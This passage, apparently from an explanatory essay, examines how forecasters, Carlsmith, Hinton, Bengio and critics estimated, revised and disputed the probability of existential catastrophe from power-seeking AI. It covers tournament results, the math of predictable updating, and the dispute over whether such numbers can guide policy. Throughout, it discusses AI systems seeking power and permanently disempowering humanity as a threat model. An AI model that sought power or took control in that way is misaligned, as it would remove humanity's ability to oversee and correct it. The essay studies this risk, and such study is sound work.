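In May 2023 the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith was about the first three premises. Multiplying their medians gives a 42% chance that people will have strong reasons to build these systems and will find safe ones much harder to make, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Including the fourth premise brings the estimates closer, to about 10% for the superforecasters and 14% for Carlsmith. Most of the gap between their overall estimates comes from the fifth premise, to which Carlsmith gave 40% and the superforecasters 5%. The superforecasters thought that even if AI systems did a trillion dollars of damage, people would very probably stop them from taking control permanently.

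The sixth premise widens the gap further. Carlsmith considers it largely an ethical question, because it concerns how bad a permanent loss of human power would be. Without it, Carlsmith's estimate would be about 5.4% and the superforecasters' about 0.5%, still roughly a tenfold difference.

The table does not establish a trend in the superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe between the two rounds. Their median overall probability rose from 0.3% to 1%, while the product of their median component probabilities fell by about three-quarters. These two measures need not be equal for a group, but some individuals' answers were also inconsistent. One superforecaster with AI expertise gave six probabilities that multiply to 0.4% and then an overall probability of 15%. The group's membership also changed between the rounds.

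The panel's answers about the separate steps are easier to interpret, although the change in membership affects these too. In May 2023 the medians were higher than before for the arrival of powerful systems and for the difficulty of making them safe, but lower for every later step towards catastrophe. This shift was similar to that among the AI researchers in the 2023 survey, who gave much earlier dates for AI but steady or lower estimates of the danger.

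Carlsmith responded in October 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He wrote that he had "updated somewhat" towards the superforecasters, but not heavily. The written arguments in their reviews had not changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to defer to their probabilities alone on long-term questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He also already knew that many thoughtful people rated the risk lower than he did.

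He accepted that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have raised his estimate, their lower numbers had to reduce it somewhat. The reduction could be small because he had probably expected their numbers to be lower. He gave no new figure. He compared their 1% with the 5% in his original report, but he had already raised his estimate above 10%, so the disagreement was larger than the comparison suggested.

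The superforecasters also answered a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that could cheaply replace human labour. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives a 2.4% chance, more than twice the 1% they gave for Carlsmith's scenario, but over a period 130 years longer.

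### Metaculus and Samotsvety

People often cite two other groups as evidence that forecasts changed quickly after ChatGPT: Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, and Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records. Most of their commonly cited figures are about when AI will arrive, not how dangerous it will be.

On the day the tournament closed, Hadshar recorded that Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 under a weak definition and by 2040 under a strong one. Both forecasts are from a single day, so they cannot show how opinion was changing.

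Anyone who bets against extinction on such a site would never lose points for being wrong, because no one would be left to score the forecast. Some forecasters have joked about this problem.

In estimates published in 2022, Samotsvety's 11 forecasters gave a combined 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first. Individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining gave a combined 14%. The group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 38% if AGI arrived by 2070. One reader pointed out that the 25% figure was about ten times the Metaculus estimate of 2% to 2.5%.

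*Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023), the group's next publication, forecast when AGI would arrive, but it defined AGI differently from the 2022 forecast. In 2022 Samotsvety gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years, meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy to a similar degree. In January 2023 it gave a 31% chance by 2030 of a system able to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. A system could pass such a test years before it transformed the economy, so the gap of more than a decade between the two dates doesn't necessarily mean that the group's expectations had changed.

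The tournament offers a somewhat fairer comparison on a related subject. Its participants estimated the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2100, one way to define transformative AI. The institute repeated the question in a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023. The superforecasters' median was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the survey. The AI experts' median fell from 25% to 5%, but only five experts answered the first time and 23 the second, so the fall may reflect only who replied. The survey also offered no rewards for accuracy, and some replies may predate ChatGPT's release.

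### How accurate the tournament forecasts were

In September 2025 the institute published a report on the 38 tournament questions that had known outcomes by the middle of that year. Both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

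| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold had been 2035 and the experts' 2030. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

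The experts were less surprised by AI, but across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both expected green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did. Individual members of both groups easily beat educated members of the public but did not beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

People with accurate short-term forecasts did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero. The results so far therefore give no reason to favor either the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3%.

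The experts' forecasts about AI came closer, but the follow-up survey suggests that siding with them on this would settle only part of the disagreement. Among superforecasters who answered the survey, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225% in the tournament, and it rose to 1% on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6% on the same assumption, so the gap between the groups shrank only from about ninefold to sixfold. Most of the difference concerned what would happen after AGI arrived, as it had between Good Judgment's superforecasters and Carlsmith.

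The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. Alongside the accuracy results, the institute announced a panel of experts who will repeatedly forecast AI progress.

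## Whether the changes reflected evidence, corrected errors or feeling

Among the people who gave a probability more than once, Carlsmith has written the most about why his changed. He published the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* in May 2023, a year after he raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10%. In it, he described the rise mainly as correcting a mistake, though he allowed that new evidence might have justified it. He also admitted that the latest AI models had alarmed him even though he had expected them. Critics who have called such estimates baseless have said little about why anyone's estimate changed.

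### Carlsmith's reasons for raising his estimate

Soon after releasing his report in 2021, Carlsmith decided that its 5% estimate of existential risk from AI was too low, and he raised it to more than 10%. He had given a 65% chance that the advanced systems he was worried about would arrive by 2070, so the 5% estimate implied a risk of about 8% if they did arrive (5% divided by 65%). When he imagined facing machines that surpass humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be "more than 8% scared". If he still put their arrival at 65%, his new estimate implies a risk of more than 15% once they exist.

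This was a correction, because the 8% followed from numbers he had already published. But feeling also played a part. The division gives only 8%, and the fear he expected to feel persuaded him that this was too low. He asked himself whether he had also received enough worrying evidence to justify doubling his estimate, answered "Maybe", and then offered the simpler explanation that he had just been wrong.

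The report's six-step method may also have pushed the number down, as a commenter had warned when Carlsmith first shared the draft. Around the end of 2021, Carlsmith collected outside reviews of the report in a post, *Reviews of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk*. One reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, had given the six premises probabilities that multiplied to 0.4%. He would otherwise have guessed a couple of percent, and he and Carlsmith suspected that the method was partly to blame. Another commenter pointed out that ten irrelevant conditions, each given a cautious 99%, lower the total by about a tenth. Carlsmith did not cite this problem in the 2023 essay.

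It is harder to tell whether the reviewers' opinions influenced him. The twelve overall estimates he collected had a median of about 3%, but two estimates of 65% or more raised the mean to about 17%. Deferring to the median would have lowered his estimate, while deferring to the mean would have raised it.

### His reaction to the newer models

Carlsmith had followed the research on scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve with more computing power and data. He expected language models to get better quickly, so the models of 2022 and 2023 should not have surprised him much. But when he tried them, he had a strong feeling that the danger was real after all.

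Carlsmith gave an example of how unreliable this kind of reaction can be. In April 2023, researchers put 25 AI characters in a simulated town, and the characters organised a Valentine's Day party. Reading about it made him feel that he was more likely to be living in a simulation himself. But a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming, and he had not doubted it. The experiment told him little that was new, but it made something he already expected vivid. He suspected that much of his growing worry about AI was the same kind of mistake.

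These reactions cannot explain most of Carlsmith's revision, because he had already raised his estimate by May 2022. He also thought many other people became much more worried after trying models like GPT-4. He may have been right about the people he knew, but the surveys and forecasting panels from that period recorded no such rise.

### The limit on expected changes of belief

Some changes of belief are predictable without being irrational. Carlsmith used a result from probability theory to separate them from mistakes. If a person is consistent, their present credence in an event, meaning the probability they give it, must equal the expected value of their credence at a later date. The expected value is the average of the possible later credences, weighted by how likely each is. If it were higher than their present credence, they would already have reason to raise their present credence.

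The chance that the credence will grow by a factor of k or more then has an upper limit:

p = E[P] ≥ kp × Pr(P ≥ kp)

Pr(P ≥ kp) ≤ 1/k

The first line holds because P is at least kp when it grows that much and at least zero otherwise. Dividing by kp gives the second line. Someone whose estimate is 1% should therefore expect at most a 50% chance that it will ever reach 2%, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 10%.

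Two of Carlsmith's examples show that a consistent person can still expect to become more worried. In the first, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a future model, will be "scary smart", and would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. In the second, which Katja Grace suggested to him, someone in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't, a sign after one mile will say so. A tenth of waterfalls are big enough to kill them.

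| Example | Chance of disaster now | After the likelier news (80%) | After the other news (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 42% | 50% | 10% |
| Waterfall | 8% | 10% | 0% |

In both rows, the present figure is the weighted average of the two later ones. For GPT-6, 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. The person's estimate will probably rise by 8 points, but it has a smaller chance of falling by 32, so the expected change is zero. In the boat, the passenger will probably see no sign and raise their estimate of the risk from 8% to 10%, even though they will probably survive.

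The mistake that worried Carlsmith looks similar from the outside. Suppose someone says in advance that a scary-smart GPT-6 would put them at only 20%, which makes their present total 18%. When the model arrives, it is exactly as capable as they expected, but they panic and go to 50%. They could lose money this way. In advance, they would happily agree to sell a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe for $30 if the model turned out scary smart, because they expect to value the ticket at $20. On the day, they think it is worth $50 and have to sell it for $30. (Carlsmith sets aside the problem of collecting on such a bet.)

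### What the rule can and cannot prove

Carlsmith's revision does not break the rule. When his estimate was 5%, he could consistently have given up to a 50% chance that it would one day reach 10%, and events with that probability are common. But the waterfall pattern cannot explain all of the rise. Even if he had become certain that advanced AI would arrive by 2070, his original figures would have implied a risk of only about 8%. To go above 10%, he also had to think that such AI would be more dangerous than he had previously estimated.

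The rule also cannot show that a group was irrational just because most of its members doubled their estimates, since they may all have responded to the same surprising event. The rule limits what people should expect beforehand, so a critic needs to know what they expected. It gives the strongest grounds for criticizing someone who calls an AI advance predictable and then raises their estimate a great deal because of it. For example, if a person is more than 50% sure that a model will reach a certain level, the rule does not allow them to double their estimate because of that achievement alone.

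The rule also assumes that the earlier estimate was consistent, which people deny when they correct an estimate. Carlsmith warned against holding on to an old number just to look consistent. Suppose a sceptic who had said 0.00002% comes to find 20% reasonable. Under the rule, a change that large had at most a one-in-a-million chance. More likely, the sceptic never worked out the first number carefully enough for this calculation to mean much, though they might conclude instead that 20% is wrong.

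Repeated swings are harder to defend. One commenter on the essay calculated that a consistent person should expect less than a 0.5% chance of moving from 20% to 30% and back ten times. By the same reasoning, each move from 1% to 10% and back has at most a 1-in-11 chance. Yet Carlsmith said in 2021 that his estimate moved between roughly those values with his mood. Grace suggested to him that people may only be able to keep some of the evidence in mind at once, so that different considerations dominate on different days. In that case, a published figure depends partly on when the author wrote it down, and a small difference between two figures may mean very little.

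### Whether later fear deserves trust

Carlsmith's correction relied on fear that he expected to feel in the future. He defended this by pointing out that his future self would have seen much more, and he thought direct experience can teach what an abstract description leaves out. For example, he would trust a soldier on the ground over a journalist to know what a casualty means, even if the journalist had the right casualty count.

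Carlsmith himself gave the best counterexample. A person with a phobia of flying knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will go up once they are on the plane, but they should not raise it in advance. He concluded that whether to trust the later self is a judgement call.

A passenger with a phobia of flying would feel the same fear on a safe flight as on a doomed one, so the fear is not evidence of danger, as crash statistics confirm. Fear of an advanced AI system would be evidence only if people felt less of it when the system was safer, and no record exists that could show whether they do. Carlsmith had also not yet seen such a system when he revised his estimate. He relied on a guess about how he would react to one, without the extra information that was supposed to make that reaction trustworthy.

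He applied the principle in both directions, saying that if his future self turned out to be calmer, he would take that as a reason to worry less now. He also noted that people often feel little when a machine finally does something they had expected to find frightening. Still, his correction is more convincing without the appeal to fear. He could reject a 92% chance of safety on the arguments alone, because it is a strong claim about machines that could outdo humans at gaining power.

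### Hinton and Bengio

The progress that Carlsmith had expected surprised Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton told *The New York Times* in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even further, but no longer thought so. He had also come to believe that digital systems have an advantage over brains, because many copies of a model can learn different things and share them immediately. Bengio said in 2023 that ChatGPT and its successors had made him expect human-level AI much sooner. He also said that the danger was emotionally hard to accept after a career spent building the technology, and that this had slowed his change of mind.

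These reasons are based on evidence, and they fit Carlsmith's view that people may reasonably become more worried if they had not expected AI to improve so soon. The same model can be important evidence for someone who did not expect it but only a vivid reminder for someone who did. But Hinton and Bengio mainly described changes in their views about timing and about how AI learns. Neither gave both an earlier and a later probability of catastrophe, so the size of the change cannot be compared with Carlsmith's.

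Experts' warnings could in turn be evidence for other people. Carlsmith considered unexpected alarm among experts a legitimate reason for concern. He added that anyone who had been waiting for experts to worry should have considered beforehand how likely that was and included that probability in their estimate.

### Thorstad's very low estimate

The philosopher David Thorstad reviewed Carlsmith's report and put the risk at 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. Most of the difference from Carlsmith's estimate comes from two premises. Thorstad gave a probability of 0.1% to the premise about the difficulty of building safe systems and 0.5% to the premise about permanent disempowerment. According to Carlsmith, Thorstad later called even this estimate "too generous" and doubted that estimating AI risk was methodologically sound.

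Carlsmith used the figure to show that someone who estimates the risk at 1 in 5 million should see at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of ever raising that estimate to 0.2%. A commenter under Carlsmith's collection of reviews laughed at the number and recommended calibration training. Another replied that extreme probabilities are not wrong in principle, since a person who considers millions of incompatible possibilities must give most of them tiny probabilities.

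Thorstad made a similar argument in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog, Reflective Altruism. He objected to the habit of assigning a probability such as 1% to a bold claim about the future without new evidence and then drawing large conclusions from it. Anyone can invent such claims, he argued, such as that everyone will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He thought bold claims should start with very low probabilities and that their supporters should supply the arguments for higher ones.

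Replying under a copy of the post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objected that people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, so Thorstad could not treat his own starting point as the default and require only the other side to argue. Chappell also thought that refusing to give a number means, in practice, giving the risk no weight. His point about starting assumptions is reasonable, but it applies to both sides, since his reply gives no more support to 5% or 10% than to Thorstad's figure.

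In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the argument behind Carlsmith's premises. Supporters often reason that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems will probably seek it. Thorstad replies that money is useful for many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument depends on the much stronger claim that many systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. As evidence against the idea that AI systems will crudely misunderstand human goals, he reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise the problem, but it is weaker evidence of what a system would do when pursuing a goal of its own.

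Thorstad's objections concern how high the estimates should be. He does not claim that mood or publicity made them change.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on unreliable probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, rejected using such numbers to justify public decisions. Astronomers can use physics to calculate the risk from asteroids, but there is neither a record of events comparable to an AI catastrophe nor a reliable theory of one. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor called "feelings dressed up as numbers".

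They also argued that a good forecasting record cannot solve the problem. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasts differ for only about one event in a hundred. For each of those events, the 1% floor lowers the second forecaster's expected logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy, by only about a hundredth of a point. The average scores therefore differ by about a ten-thousandth of a point. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so detecting the difference takes about 10,000², or a hundred million, forecasts.

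That calculation assumes that the two people forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, most of the random variation cancels out and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough, which is still far more than anyone could be expected to make. A forecaster's record therefore cannot show whether moving from 0.1% to 0.5% was an improvement.

Narayanan and Kapoor offered social explanations for high estimates. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then hear the same message from their colleagues. In the AI safety community, they wrote, a high estimate seems to have become a way to show commitment. These claims address why estimates are high, not why they change. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that little evidence could change anyone's mind in either direction, and suspected that forecasts mostly reflect what people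 believed before they joined the community. That fits the tournament participants who held their positions, but it does not explain why Carlsmith doubled his estimate or why some concerned forecasters lowered theirs.

The same is true of *Red teaming existential risk from AI*. This post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that experts share everyone else's cognitive biases, so their agreement is a poor substitute for evidence. Shared bias could make estimates too high in every year, but a critic who used it to explain a rise or fall would have to show that the bias grew or shrank.

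In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman argued that probability estimates for unique or rare events are useful in general and can help with policy. She worked for Metaculus but was giving her own views. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a different objection, asking how they could be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if the risk is so uncertain.

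Another reader noticed a problem with comparing estimates from different years. People can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it, but AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. An estimate of AI risk therefore includes a guess about how people will respond, and it can fall because they responded well, even if the author learned nothing new about the technology. Ord distinguishes this kind of change in the risk from a change in the evidence, and readers cannot tell from a single probability which occurred.

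The debate over whether to use probabilities at all has continued. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but recommends that policymakers also describe uncertainty in ways that do not require a probability.

### Social pressure on published numbers

A published estimate can also differ from what its author believes. Rob, the commenter who had told Carlsmith in 2021 that 5% was far too low, worried that people in effective altruism tended to understate AI risk in public. He pointed to a 2016 post in which Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy gave only a lower limit, "at least 10%", for the chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Carlsmith's later "greater than 10%" is also a lower limit. If such caution weakened as the subject became more respectable, published figures could rise while private beliefs stayed the same.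 Rob offered no evidence that this had happened in Carlsmith's case.

Carlsmith thought social pressure mostly keeps estimates from changing. People who have publicly dismissed a risk or despaired over it find it embarrassing to change their minds, and their friends may hold it against them. He considered this a bigger obstacle than any wish to be consistent, and urged people not to mock those who revise their estimates.
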